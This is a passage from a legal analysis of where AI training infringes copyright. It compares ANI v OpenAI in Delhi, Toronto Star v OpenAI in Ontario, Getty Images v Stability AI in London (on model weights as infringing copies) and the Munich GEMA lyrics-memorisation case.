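Sending a web page involves copying at every stage. The server reads the story from its disk into working memory, divides it into packets and passes them to the network. Each router on the route briefly stores each packet, sends it on and discards it. If ANI's server is in Delhi, a little of this storage took place in India. Justice Bansal held that even temporary storage counts as reproduction, so on that broad definition OpenAI's fourth step is not quite right.

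Section 52(1)(b) of the Act, which Parliament added in 2012, permits the transient or incidental storage of a work "purely in the technical process of electronic transmission" or of communication to the public. The routers' copies fit that description, and the copy in the server's working memory most likely does too. Even if it does not, ANI would have little basis to object to that copy, since it put the server online to send pages to anyone who requested them.

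The exception in section 52(1)(b) probably covers the momentary copies made in sending an ANI story abroad. ANI might object that storage is not "purely" technical when it is the first stage of building a commercial training set. But a router handles a packet in the same way whatever the recipient intends to do with it. If the recipient's plans mattered, whether an internet provider infringed copyright could depend on what its customers later did with a page. The next clause, section 52(1)(c), also supports this reading. It permits transient storage for providing links, access or integration, but only where the owner has not expressly prohibited them and the person responsible has no reason to believe that the copy is infringing. Parliament did not put these conditions into section 52(1)(b).

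This weakens the idea of a chain. Access needs no permission, and the Act excuses the transient copies, so on these facts the steps in India are lawful on their own. Linking them to storage in the United States creates an infringement under Indian law only if the Act covers that storage, which is the point in dispute. Section 51 defines copyright infringement by reference to particular acts, unlike fraud, which often consists of steps that are each harmless.

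The exception would not help a developer whose crawler ran on a computer in India and saved the pages there before sending them abroad in batches. Those files would outlast the transmission, and the developer would have made them to collect the pages. Whoever ran the crawler would have reproduced ANI's works in India, and would need a licence or another exception such as fair dealing. OpenAI's territorial argument would then fail for the first copy, even if all later copying and training took place in the United States.

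### Hosting and third-party collection

ANI's reply assumes that its website is in India, but a website can be stored in several countries at once. Many news sites use a content delivery network, a service that keeps copies of pages on computers around the world and answers each request from a nearby one. A crawler in the United States might therefore receive a Delhi news story from a computer that is also in the United States.

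The table lists some routes by which an ANI story could have reached a training dataset in the United States. The July judgment does not find that any particular article followed any of them.

| Route | What happens in India after publication | Where the first lasting copy appears |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's crawler in the US requests the page from a server in India | The server sends the page | United States |
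| OpenAI's crawler in the US receives the page from a delivery network's US machine | Nothing directly connected with the request | United States |
| An archive such as Common Crawl collects the page, and OpenAI downloads the archive | At most, a server sends the page to the archive's crawler | On the archive's computers |
| A crawler takes the story from the website of an ANI subscriber | It depends on where the subscriber's pages are | Where the crawler saves it |
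| A crawler running in India saves the page and sends it abroad later | A server sends the page and the crawler stores it | India |

OpenAI's argument succeeds on the first two routes and fails on the last, at least for the first copy. For the archive and the subscriber's website, the result depends on where the collecting computer saved the page and who controlled it. Justice Bansal's chain clearly begins in India on the first and last routes. On the second, it is hard to say that anything was accessed "from India", except in the sense that the story is Indian.

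A court could adopt that looser sense and hold that the chain begins in India whenever the work originates there. The result would no longer depend on a publisher's choice of hosting company, which seems a poor reason for a statute to apply or not. But the Act would cover Indian works wherever in the world somebody copied them, which is very close to the extraterritorial effect that Justice Bansal said it cannot have. OpenAI's approach also makes the result depend on a commercial choice, namely where the developer stores its data, but it is at least based on where the restricted act takes place.

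ANI faces a further problem if a third party collected its pages. Under section 51, the infringer is the person who does the restricted act. If an archive collected a page in 2021 and OpenAI downloaded the archive in 2022, it was the archive that accessed the page. A court would need some reason to treat that access as OpenAI's act, such as evidence that OpenAI commissioned the crawl. OpenAI is responsible for its own download, which is a new reproduction, but no part of that download may have happened in India.

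This difficulty matters in practice because ANI has accused OpenAI of taking its content from subscribers as well as from ANI's own site. ANI keeps the copyright in a report it has licensed to a newspaper, but if a crawler copied the report from the newspaper's page, it would be wrong to say that training starts at ANI's website in India.

At trial, each side would hold part of the evidence. ANI knows where its pages were hosted and may have server logs showing which crawlers visited. OpenAI knows which datasets it used and where its own crawlers ran. If the appeal judges read the July finding narrowly, as leaving the question open, this evidence could determine whether the court finds that any copying took place in India. If they accept OpenAI's argument in full, most of this evidence becomes irrelevant, except any showing that somebody working for OpenAI stored the articles in India.

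### Toronto Star v OpenAI

Eight months before the Delhi ruling, an Ontario court ruled on a similar sequence of events. Canadian news organisations, including the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail and CBC/Radio-Canada, had sued OpenAI over the scraping of their websites. OpenAI asked the Superior Court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction or, failing that, to decline it because Ontario was not the appropriate place to hear it. Justice Kimmel dismissed the claims against four OpenAI companies and allowed those against six others to continue, in a ruling that Wolanski and Taillieu date to 7 November 2025 in *Ontario Court Confirms Authority Over Challenges to AI Content Use*.

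Sookman (2025), who writes on Canadian copyright law, gives the fullest account of the Ontario ruling. To sue a foreign defendant in Ontario, a claimant must show a recognised connection between the dispute and the province. The judge found three: OpenAI companies carried on business in Ontario, there was a good arguable case that some of them had infringed copyright there, and contracts connected with the dispute had been made there. A "good arguable case" is a low threshold, which the court applies to the claimant's allegations rather than to tested evidence.

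The judge's approach to scraping and location resembled the one later taken in Delhi. She identified acts including crawling and scraping from online locations hosted in Ontario or elsewhere in Canada, sending the data abroad, and using it to build and train models that OpenAI then offered to Canadian customers. To link these acts to Canada, she relied heavily on *SOCAN*, a Supreme Court of Canada decision under which Canadian copyright law can apply to an internet transmission if Canada is the country of either transmission or reception. Under *SOCAN*, the relevant factors include the locations of the content provider, the host server, the intermediaries and the end user.

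If that approach applied to training, it would help ANI, because a page sent from an Indian server originates in India. But Sookman points out that *SOCAN* concerned the right to communicate a work to the public. A communication has a sender and a recipient, so it makes sense to connect it with both their countries. For reproduction, he cites two later decisions of Canada's federal courts, *Sirius Canada* and *Maier Estate*, in which the judges considered only where the copy was fixed in a material form. On his reading, copying onto a server outside Canada does not infringe Canadian copyright, even if the source was in Canada. The Ontario judge did not mention either decision.

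OpenAI draws the same distinction in India, and it is the part of the comparison that helps the company most. Canadian decisions do not bind Indian courts, and the two countries' statutes are worded differently. But the decisions show that judges can take a broad view of where a communication happens and still hold that a reproduction happens where the copy is.

The Ontario ruling did not settle the point. According to Sookman, OpenAI had not used a procedure for asking the judge to dismiss the claims as outside the territory of the Canadian Act. The judge treated the Act's reach as irrelevant to whether the court could hear this kind of dispute, and left OpenAI free to raise it later. National Law Review (2026) describes the decision as confirming that US companies can face suits in Canada even when their servers, staff and headquarters are elsewhere, which concerns jurisdiction. Justice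 Bansal reached a similar result on jurisdiction but also addressed the reach of the Indian statute, and OpenAI now asks the appeal judges to undo that part of the ruling.

The Canadian publishers also have a claim that does not depend on where OpenAI made its copies. They say their websites' terms of use prohibited scraping for commercial purposes, and the judge found a good arguable case that the terms bound OpenAI and that it broke them. Access alone can breach such a contract, even though copyright law does not restrict access. Sookman doubts that this part of the ruling is secure, because the judge did not examine whether OpenAI knew of the terms or how an automated crawler could accept them. ANI's case, as Justice Bansal described it, alleges only copyright infringement, on two counts. To succeed on the training claim, ANI must therefore show a restricted act within the reach of the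 Indian statute.

OpenAI was appealing the Ontario decision when Sookman wrote in December 2025. He thought the finding that the company carried on business in Ontario could also be challenged, because it rested entirely on virtual activities, such as crawling websites and serving customers online, and two Supreme Court of Canada decisions that the judge did not cite had required a physical presence.

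## Why Getty Images dropped its UK training claim

In Delhi, Professor Scaria cited the training claim that Getty Images had abandoned. Getty had pursued the claim for almost two and a half years, through an early attempt by Stability AI to end it and nearly two weeks of evidence at trial. Getty dropped it because it could not prove that anyone had copied its pictures onto a computer in Britain.

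### Proving a copy in the UK

Getty sued Stability on 16 January 2023. Its training claim alleged primary infringement, meaning that Stability had itself made unlawful copies. Under section 17 of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, copying includes storing a work electronically, as it does under Indian law. But section 16 gives the owner the exclusive right to copy the work "in the United Kingdom", so a claimant has to prove that the copying took place there. The corresponding Indian provision, section 14, does not mention a place.

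The claim therefore depended on where the files had been copied, and only indirectly on where the training took place. Saving one picture on a laptop in London could infringe UK copyright even if all the training took place on processors in the United States. An engineer in London could also direct a training run on American computers without making a copy in Britain.

Getty did not know where Stability had kept the files. In paragraph 43 of its particulars of claim, the document that set out its case, it pointed to the number of Stability's developers who lived and worked in the UK and asked the court to infer that somebody had downloaded Getty's pictures onto computers there.

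### The evidence in 2023

In July 2023, before filing a defence, Stability applied for summary judgment, which lets a court end a claim without a trial if the claim has no realistic prospect of success. The High Court of England and Wales (2023) set out both sides' evidence in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder and then chief executive, said the company had been renting computers in Amazon's American data centres since November 2021. In late May 2022 he gave two researchers who lived outside the UK access to them, and their work led to the release of Stable Diffusion that August. He was confident that no employee in the UK had ever worked on the model.

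Peter O'Donoghue, Stability's chief financial officer, had checked Amazon's billing records. He said that Stability had bought processing for the training only in Amazon's American regions. Stability's London office, in Notting Hill, had ordinary laptops and no racks of servers.

Getty responded by citing interviews Mostaque had given. In one, he said Stability had taken programmers out of Russia, that others came from Ukraine, and that it had "fast tracked their residency in the UK". In the same interview, he said people from LAION, the non-profit that compiled the training data, had been "here" and worked closely with Stability. He did not explain these remarks in his witness statements. He had asked his staff to check whether particular employees had worked on the model, but he did not tell the court what they were told.

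The start date was also in doubt. Mostaque said work began in late May 2022, three months before the release. Getty's expert, Professor Hany Farid, thought such software usually took nine months or more to reach its final training stage. In an interview published in January 2023, Mostaque himself had spoken of starting about 14 months earlier. If the work began earlier than Stability said, its account might have left out people or computers in the UK.

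The interviews suggested that there were developers in Britain, but not that images were copied there. The billing records came closer to showing copying, since they included small charges for moving data between Amazon's London data centres and three in the United States, but O'Donoghue had not yet found out what the data was. Farid said the transfers were large enough to include many images. If they contained Getty's pictures, there would have been copies on servers in London, whether or not anyone opened them on a laptop.

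On 1 December 2023, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith let the claim go to trial. She thought Stability's evidence would give "strong support" to a finding that no training or development had taken place in the UK, and added, "This is not, however, the trial of this action" (quoted in The Global Legal Post, *High Court allows Getty Images’ IP dispute with Stability AI to go*). She called Getty's original inference "somewhat weak" because it relied only on where the developers were (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Justice Joanna Smith rules Getty UK copyright lawsuit v Stability AI can*, 2023). The added evidence made the case realistic. The law firm Reed Smith notes that she did not expect Getty to plead more than an inference at that stage, since Stability held the relevant information.

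She also listed what she expected the trial evidence to cover, including the London transfers, the work of each UK developer, and the computers Stability had used before February 2022.

### A more detailed case, too late

Stability disclosed about 9,000 documents, first in redacted form in November 2024 and then in full in January 2025. Getty's lawyers finished reviewing them by mid-February. On 4 April they served a 28-page statement describing what they believed had happened in the UK, and asked for permission to rely on it at the trial in June.

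Getty conceded in a footnote that it did not allege that the "Final Training" of Stable Diffusion on the datasets in its statement had taken place in the UK. This left mainly earlier development work, such as selecting and cleaning the pictures. The High Court of England and Wales (2025), in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, recorded Getty's most specific allegation, which concerned DeepFloyd, a four-person team with three members who lived and worked in the UK. Getty said the team had filtered LAION's data to produce a smaller dataset that Stability then used for training.

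Getty argued that the team must have looked at sample pictures on their own computers while testing the filters. It said they probably used notebook software, which runs code and shows the results on the same page, and that displaying pictures there was likely to save them on the user's machine. It also alleged that the team had downloaded sets of test images because the filters would run faster on a local computer.

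On 1 May 2025 the judge refused permission for this part of the statement. The trial was about five weeks away, and Stability would have needed new witness evidence and perhaps another expert to respond. Getty had not explained its delay, and she found no document supporting the existence of the test sets. She did allow most of the material about which LAION datasets Stability had used, and Getty could still question witnesses about the disclosed documents. The allegations she described did not include the London transfers, which had been the most direct evidence of copies in the UK in 2023.

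Two members of the DeepFloyd team, Mikhail Konstantinov and Daria Bakshandaeva, denied downloading any LAION images and denied working on Stable Diffusion. The second denial is hard to reconcile with the published description of version 2.0, which included thanks to the DeepFloyd team for creating its training dataset. In the trial judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (High Court of England and Wales, 2025), Justice Smith wrote that Konstantinov had not been a candid witness, but she did not say the same of Bakshandaeva.

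Even so, the team's part in preparing the data would not have proved Getty's claim. Getty had to show that pictures had come to the UK, and a programmer in London can filter pictures stored in America by sending instructions to the computer that holds them.

### The withdrawal in June 2025

The trial opened on 9 June 2025. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), which analysed the case that July, thought Stability's witnesses largely withstood cross-examination. The witnesses said that all the work took place on cloud servers outside the UK, that nobody needed to download training data to British computers, and that those computers were not powerful enough for training or development. The last point is weaker than it sounds, because saving pictures takes far less computing power than training a model on them.

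Stability's evidence had gaps. The employee who had searched for its UK laptops accepted that his method was flawed. Stability did not call Mostaque as a witness. It also decided not to call Richard Vencu, who had worked on its training infrastructure from February 2022, the day before he was due to testify. But Getty had the burden of proof, and these gaps did not prove that copying had taken place in Britain. Taylor Wessing found no "smoking gun" linking the activity to the UK, although it thought some of the new lines of enquiry had deserved to be followed up.

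In a letter dated 20 June, Getty said its decision to abandon the claim "reflects the impact of oral evidence", according to the judge's December 2025 ruling on the final order, the High Court of England and Wales' *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). The decision became public on 25 June, the first day of closing arguments, when *Getty Images drops Stability AI copyright infringement claims from UK trial* (Hersey, 2025) reported it. In its written closing, Getty called the decision "pragmatic" and cited evidential difficulties and a lack of witnesses with the relevant knowledge, according to Pinsent Masons.

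Getty dropped its output claim at the same time for a different reason. Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the pictures in evidence, which gave Getty most of what it could have won on that claim. Newsday reported a suggestion that Getty might also have wanted to focus on a similar copyright claim in the United States. That may have been a factor, but Getty's own explanation fits how the trial went well enough.

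### What the court left undecided

In the trial judgment, Justice Smith recorded Getty's acknowledgement that there was no evidence of training or development in the UK. She also wrote, slightly more strongly, that it was "now accepted" that neither had taken place there. But she made no finding of her own about where the model was trained. She did not need to, because Getty had withdrawn the claim and Stability had not asked for a declaration that it had trained the model abroad.

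The judge also did not decide whether training would have infringed copyright if it had taken place in Britain. According to Taylor Wessing, Stability did not separately dispute that training involved copying, or rely on the UK exception for temporary copies. It argued that the copying took place outside Britain and that it was not responsible for some early versions of the model. If Getty had found evidence of copying in Britain, Stability might have had little left to argue about the copying itself.

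Some press reports described the outcome differently. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that the court had dismissed the copyright claim because the training took place outside the UK. The same article quoted the judge as saying that Getty "may be able to maintain such a case" in the country where the training took place. She was leaving open a claim under that country's law, so her remark does not support the idea that training abroad is lawful everywhere.

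Reed Smith concluded from the 2023 decision that training outside the UK would not infringe copyright under English law. That is probably right if every copy is made and kept outside the UK, because section 16 refers to acts in the United Kingdom. But the statute is better authority for this than the Getty case, because both sides in Getty assumed it and argued only about the facts. English courts do not treat an assumption shared by both parties as a binding ruling.

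Getty also did not argue that taking pictures from a British website was enough. It alleged that Stability had scraped millions of images from its sites, including gettyimages.co.uk, but it used the allegation to show whose pictures Stability had copied. In the 2023 decision, the judge noted that both sides agreed that only paragraph 43 of the original claim connected the training with the UK. That paragraph was about downloads onto British computers. In May 2025 she wrote that the pleaded case had always concerned "only the downloading (and thus also storage) of images in the UK".

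Getty came closest to a wider argument in an early draft of its April 2025 statement, where it alleged that viewing and caching images (keeping temporary copies) also infringed its rights. It removed those allegations before the hearing. They concerned people in Britain looking at pictures, so they too depended on something arriving in the UK.

ANI's argument runs in the opposite direction, from a website in India to storage in America. The London court did not have to consider whether a request to a British web server could bring a foreign copy within UK law, and it described Getty's websites without saying where their servers were. Getty did not try the argument, which suggests that its lawyers thought it was unlikely to succeed, but the court did not rule that access from the UK is irrelevant.

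### The citation in Delhi

In the Delhi judgment, the footnote to Scaria's point about the withdrawn claim cites the wrong London decision, [2025] EWHC 38 (Ch). The High Court of England and Wales issued that decision, *Getty Images and others -v- Stability AI* (2025), on 14 January 2025, five months before Getty dropped the claim.

The decision concerned who could sue. One claimant was photographer Thomas Barwick's company, and Getty wanted it to represent more than 50,000 photographers and other contributors who had licensed pictures exclusively to Getty. The judge refused. Bird & Bird, Stability's solicitors, explain in *Stability AI defeats Getty Images’ copyright claims in first of its kind* that the court would have had to check whether each contributor's work had been used in training. The decision did not settle where the training took place.

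The mistake may come from using one decision's number to refer to the whole dispute. The law firm Milbank also cited the case as EWHC 38 in a client alert. The trial judgment is number 2863 of the same year. Its paragraphs 9 and 18 discuss the withdrawal and support Scaria's account of it, so the wrong number does not undermine his factual point.

Justice Bansal of the Delhi High Court did not address the withdrawn claim in his analysis of jurisdiction. He wrote in the introduction to his judgment that Indian courts often draw on foreign decisions but must remember that the underlying legislation may differ. The phrase "in the United Kingdom" in section 16 is one such difference, and he could have cited it as a reason not to follow the assumption shared by the parties in London. OpenAI could have replied that section 1(2) of the Indian Act imposes the same limit in more general words.

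## Whether a model trained abroad is an infringing copy in the UK

By the end of the trial, Getty Images had one copyright claim left, which did not depend on any copying in Britain. Getty alleged that Stability AI had committed secondary infringement by making Stable Diffusion available to people in the UK, because the model's weights were an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) calls the judgment the first major UK ruling on how copyright and trade mark law apply to developing and deploying a generative AI model. The copyright ruling covers only deployment, however, because Getty had withdrawn its claim about development.

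### How UK law treats an article made abroad

Sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act prohibit certain dealings with an "article" that is an infringing copy of a work. Section 22 covers importing it into the UK, except for private and domestic use. Section 23 covers possessing it in the course of a business, selling it, hiring it out and distributing it. A person infringes only if they know, or have reason to believe, that the article is an infringing copy.

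Under section 27(2), an article is an infringing copy if making it infringed copyright. This rarely covers articles made abroad, because copying abroad does not infringe UK copyright. Under section 27(3), an article that someone has imported, or proposes to import, is also an infringing copy if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement". This hypothetical test applied to the London wholesaler's imported novels.

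The test in section 27(3) takes account of events abroad without making them unlawful. It starts with something that arrives in the UK, whereas the Delhi High Court started with storage in America and brought it within Indian law by linking it to access in India.

The test also makes the law of the place of training irrelevant. Even if an American court ruled a developer's training lawful, an English court would still have to consider whether the same acts would have infringed copyright if done in Britain. The developer could presumably rely on UK exceptions, such as the one for computer analysis in non-commercial research.

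Getty argued that the weights met the test. According to the High Court's trial judgment, the parties agreed that the training had involved storing Getty's pictures, and that making the weights required repeatedly exposing them to the training data. Getty said that this would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the UK, and that the weights therefore became an infringing copy when people there downloaded them.

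Stability called this interpretation "exorbitant" and said that the model had "never had the slightest acquaintance with a UK Copyright Work". This is unpersuasive as an objection about where the model was made, because Parliament wrote section 27(3) for articles made abroad, which often have no connection with the UK until they arrive. Stability had better arguments about the meaning of "article" and "infringing copy".

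### Whether downloaded weights can be an "article"

The Act does not define "article". Stability said the word meant a physical object. It cited a legal dictionary whose examples were all tangible, and argued that nobody can import or possess pure information. Getty replied that the word has a wider meaning in phrases such as "news article".

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith thought the word "article" had little meaning of its own and depended on its context. Sections 22 and 23 refer to an article which is an infringing copy, so if a copy can be intangible, an article can be too. Under section 17, copying includes storing a work "in any medium by electronic means". In 1988 such media included floppy disks and magnetic tape. But English courts generally treat a statute as "always speaking" and interpret it in light of later technology, much as Justice Bansal did in Delhi when he treated machine learning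 as research. She held that "any medium" includes cloud storage, and that an electronic copy stored there can be an article.

Justice Smith added that a narrower meaning would leave authors without protection when both the copy and the dealing in it were electronic. On importing, Stability relied on a case about shoes, in which the judge had said that the import happened when the goods physically arrived. Justice Smith did not think that remark set a wider rule. She also declined to consult Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, because courts do so only when a statute is ambiguous or obscure, or leads to absurdity.

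Part of this reasoning is open to doubt. The judge described the cloud as having "no physical instantiation", but a file in the cloud is stored on disks in a data centre. Only the transmission of a download is intangible. Unlike a disc carried into Britain in a suitcase, a downloaded file stays on the foreign server, and a new copy is made on a disk in Britain.

A download could therefore be more accurately treated as copying in the UK than as an import. If the file contained somebody's work, the work's owner could sue for primary infringement, which would narrow the gap in protection that worried the judge. Popple and Acton (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, suggest that the Court of Appeal might decide that Parliament meant the rules on primary infringement to deal with intangible infringements of this kind.

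### What the experts agreed about the weights

Whether the weights were an infringing copy depended on what they contained. Getty did not allege that Stable Diffusion was a copy of Getty's pictures or stored any of them. The technical evidence mostly supported this concession, with one important qualification.

During training, software compresses each picture into a shorter numerical form and adds random noise to it. The network predicts the noise, and the software adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. The software processes the pictures in small batches. A single picture has a limited effect, because the other pictures in the batch may push the weights in different directions. Patterns that many pictures share have a much greater effect. To generate a new image, the trained network starts with random noise and removes it in stages, guided by the user's prompt.

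Professor Brox, Stability's technical expert, illustrated the point with file sizes. The LAION-5B dataset takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded. The weights for versions 1.1 to 1.4 fit into a 3.44-gigabyte file, roughly 64,000 times smaller. That is just over half a byte for each of the dataset's 5.85 billion pictures, less than a computer normally uses to store one letter. Getty did not challenge this evidence.

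The calculation shows that the weights cannot hold all the pictures, but it does not rule out that they hold some. The average picture in the dataset takes up about 38 kilobytes, so a 3.44-gigabyte file could hold about 90,000 of them if it contained nothing else.

The experts for both sides agreed that some storage of this kind can happen. Stable Diffusion usually produces images distinct from its training examples, but it can also produce "nearly identical" ones, which the experts called memorised images. A network can use most of its weights for general patterns and a few for particular pictures. As with text, the main cause is thought to be repeating a picture in the dataset or repeating the training. Unusual pictures are more likely to be memorised because they share few patterns with the rest.

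Nobody produced evidence that the model had memorised any of the pictures in Getty's copyright claim, or had generated an image derived from one. Getty said it did not need such evidence, because section 27 is about how an article was made. The judgment therefore does not establish that image models never store training pictures. *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* notes that the judge's finding rested partly on evidence and partly on Getty's concessions, and has drawn both intense criticism and praise.

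Getty may have based its argument on the making of the weights because that covered every Getty picture used in training, a number Getty put in the millions. A case about memorisation would have covered only the pictures Getty could show the model had retained, perhaps a handful. A future claimant with proof of memorisation could bring that narrower case, and the judge's ruling that an article can be intangible would help.

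### Why the judge required a copy

Both sides relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about devices that let PlayStation consoles run copied games. While a game ran, the console's memory chip held parts of it for a fraction of a second at a time. Mr Justice Laddie ruled that the chip was an infringing copy for as long as it held the data.

Getty quoted his remark that an article becomes infringing "because of the manner in which it is made" and need not remain in that state. Stability accepted that brief storage is enough, but said the article must have contained a copy at some point, as the memory chip had.

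Justice Smith agreed with Stability. "Infringing copy" is a defined phrase, but she thought the ordinary meaning of its words still helped to interpret the definition. She followed a 2018 pensions ruling in which the judge said that Parliament seldom chooses a defined expression as an arbitrary label. Section 17 also defines "copies" for this part of the Act. She could not see how an article could be an infringing copy if it had never contained a copy.

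In her view, "making" something intangible means producing the record that later enters the UK, not the earlier process of working out the information in it. Here, that record was the file of weights, which did not reproduce a photograph. She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" that they had learnt in training.

Her use of *Sony v Ball* is convincing if the processors used in training are distinguished from the model's weights. Getty's pictures were briefly in the memory of Amazon's processors, and if those processors had been imported at that moment, they would have resembled the console's chip. But the processors stayed in their data centre, and people in Britain downloaded the weights, which on the agreed facts had never contained the pictures.

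The place of training made no difference to this part of the ruling. If Stability had trained the same model in London, saving the pictures could have been primary infringement, but the model's weights still would not have been an infringing copy on the judge's interpretation. Another company could therefore have distributed them without committing secondary infringement.

Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* summarises the practical effect differently, saying that importing a model into the UK is not secondary infringement where the model was trained abroad and its weights do not store the work. The lack of a stored copy is enough to defeat a claim about the weights. Training abroad protects the developer from a separate claim about the training.

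### The case for looking at how the model was made

The wording of section 27 supports Getty's argument. The definition refers to an article's "making" and does not say that the finished article must contain the work. Parliament could easily have added that requirement. In its grounds of appeal, which Popple and Acton list, Getty says the judge ignored a clear definition and imported a condition from section 17. It also calls her reasoning about "making" circular, since she appears to assume that the article must be a copy to decide which acts count as making it.

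Her distinction between creating information and recording it also fits a neural network poorly. An author can think of a sentence before writing it down, but a network's weights are recorded in the processors' memory from the start of training. The software overwrites them at every step, while the pictures used in that step are also in memory, so saving the finished file is only the last of many recordings.

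Getty also relied on the purpose of the Act. Its barrister, Lindsay Lane KC, stressed the importance of stopping people from carrying out infringing acts abroad and then importing the results. The judge answered that Parliament cannot have intended section 27 to cover a model that is not an infringing copy. This answer assumes the conclusion, because the parties disagreed about whether the model was an infringing copy.

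A better answer relies on the word "constituted" in section 27(3), which requires that making the article would have constituted an infringement, not merely involved one. In training, the infringement would lie in saving the pictures and loading them into memory. A developer who did that and then abandoned the project would have infringed just as much as one who finished the model. The weights result from that copying, but producing them is not itself an act of copying.

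Getty's interpretation would also be hard to confine to AI. Popple and Acton warn that it could cover any article whose production benefited from an infringing work at any stage. If a historian abroad photocopied a rival's book without permission and consulted the photocopy while writing a new book, the new book could count as an infringing copy. Few people would call it a copy if it took none of the rival's wording.

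Getty could reply that the historian might have bought the rival's book, while nobody can train a model on pictures without copying them. The difference is real, but section 27 does not mention it either, so the court would have to decide how closely the copying must be connected to the making of the model. The judge declined to rely on analogies, which she found controversial and of no real assistance.

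A wide interpretation would also affect businesses that took no part in the training. Section 23 covers possession in the course of a business, so a design studio that kept the weights on its computers could infringe the copyright in millions of pictures once it had reason to believe the weights were an infringing copy. The judge's conclusion seems right, although the word "constituted" and the ordinary meaning of "copy" support it better than her remarks about Parliament's purpose do.

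### Downloads and remote services

The judge also made findings of fact in case a higher court disagreed with her about the law. Stability had published several versions of the model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and people in the UK had downloaded them, perhaps millions of times. She would have treated these downloads as imports. It did not matter whether Stability or the user imported the model, because section 27(3) requires only that the article has been or is going to be imported. She also held Stability responsible for distributing versions 1.6, 2.x and XL in the course of business.

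Stability would have struggled to deny knowledge. In an internal chat on 7 June 2022, about two months before the first release, its staff discussed removing watermarks from the dataset and predicted that people would complain about the use of their copyrighted data without payment. A February 2023 email described models then in development as "not releasable" because of copyright issues. After the trial, the parties gave the judge an agreed document indicating that Stability would admit knowledge if Getty's interpretation of the Act was correct.

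So if Getty wins its legal argument, it has most of what it needs for the downloaded versions, but it would still have to prove that it owned the copyright in each work. Justice Smith rejected its claim to two photographs of storm clouds over the Gabba cricket ground because Getty could not show that the photographer had worked for the company through which it claimed ownership.

DreamStudio, by contrast, was a web service that ran the model on computers outside the UK, and its users never received the weights. Getty accepted that this involved no import, and the judge said this part of the claim had to fail whatever section 27 meant. She said the same of the Developer Platform, which gave other companies' software remote access to the model.

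Popple and Acton point out that this would give Stability a way round a defeat on appeal, since it could stop offering downloads and continue to run the model abroad. Users could still enter the same prompts and receive the same images. A company that publishes its weights would then face a greater risk of secondary infringement than one that keeps them on a foreign server, even if both had trained their models in the same way. The images could still infringe copyright in the UK if they reproduced protected works, but Getty had dropped its claim over the model's outputs.

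### The appeal

The High Court of Justice gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Justice Smith called the issue a "pure question of law" on which reasonable lawyers might disagree. She let Getty argue all its grounds, without accepting that every one had a real prospect of success. Pinsent Masons had announced a hearing for November 2026, but no judgment had followed by 5 December. Popple and Acton expected one within about two months of the hearing, or by the end of January 2027.

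The Court of Appeal could agree with Justice Smith that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work. Developers could then continue to offer models trained abroad for download in the UK without risking secondary infringement, as long as the weights had never stored the claimant's works.

The court could also decide for Stability on the ground that an article must be tangible. Stability can argue this in its response to Getty's appeal, without appealing itself, and Popple and Acton think the court might well agree, especially if it is willing to look at the parliamentary debates. A ruling on this ground would have a wider effect on other cases. Downloading a model from abroad could not be secondary infringement even if the weights had memorised protected works, and the copyright owner would have to rely on the rules on primary infringement. The same would apply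 to pirated e-books and software downloaded without any disc or other object entering the country.

If Getty wins, training abroad will no longer protect a developer that knowingly distributes the resulting weights in the UK, unless the training would have been lawful there. Hosted services would probably remain outside the rule. The appeal cannot settle whether Stable Diffusion stores any of Getty's pictures, because Getty did not allege at trial that it does. In Munich, GEMA alleged that OpenAI's models had stored its members' lyrics, and the court agreed.

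## How the Munich court found copying in Germany

GEMA, the German collecting society, had a kind of evidence about model weights that Getty Images lacked. When its lawyers asked ChatGPT for the words of well-known German songs, ChatGPT gave recognisable lyrics without searching the web. The Munich Regional Court I concluded that the songs were in the models and that OpenAI had therefore copied them. The court explained in detail why memorised text is a copy, but wrote much less about where that copy was.

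### Nine songs and two OpenAI companies

The case concerned the lyrics of nine songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and three songs by Rolf Zuckowski. In late 2024 the lyricists gave GEMA the exclusive right to use these lyrics in AI systems, so that it could sue over them.

The judgment of the Munich court (LG München I) appears in the Bavarian state's legal database as *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). GEMA sued two OpenAI companies, one Irish and one American. The Irish company has offered ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) since 14 December 2023. The American company ran the service there from its launch in November 2022 until then, and still supplies the mobile app. The models in dispute were GPT-4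 and GPT-4o.

GEMA's lawyers used short prompts in German. They asked for a song's lyrics by title, who wrote it and how the chorus went, and then for the first and second verses. They tested GPT-4 through the ordinary chatbot and GPT-4o through custom versions of ChatGPT that they set up with online search switched off. ChatGPT did not search the web for any of the answers in evidence, so it could not have retrieved them from there when prompted.

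GEMA won its claims over the copies in the models and over ChatGPT's answers. It lost a third claim, that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. It did not sue over copying into a training dataset, which is the main part of ANI's training claim in Delhi.

### How the answers proved memorisation

OpenAI accepted that the lyrics had been in its training data but denied that the models stored them. It argued that a model's parameters reflect relationships between words across the whole dataset, and that the probability of a particular sequence arises only when the model processes a prompt. It also pointed out that nearly all the answers differed from the original lyrics, which it said showed that the model was producing new text rather than repeating the lyrics.

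The court decided the point by comparing the model's answers with the lyrics, without examining the weights. Relying on computer science research, it reasoned that if the training data is known, a long enough match in response to a simple prompt shows that the model has memorised the text. It considered the lyrics too long and complex for the matches to be chance.

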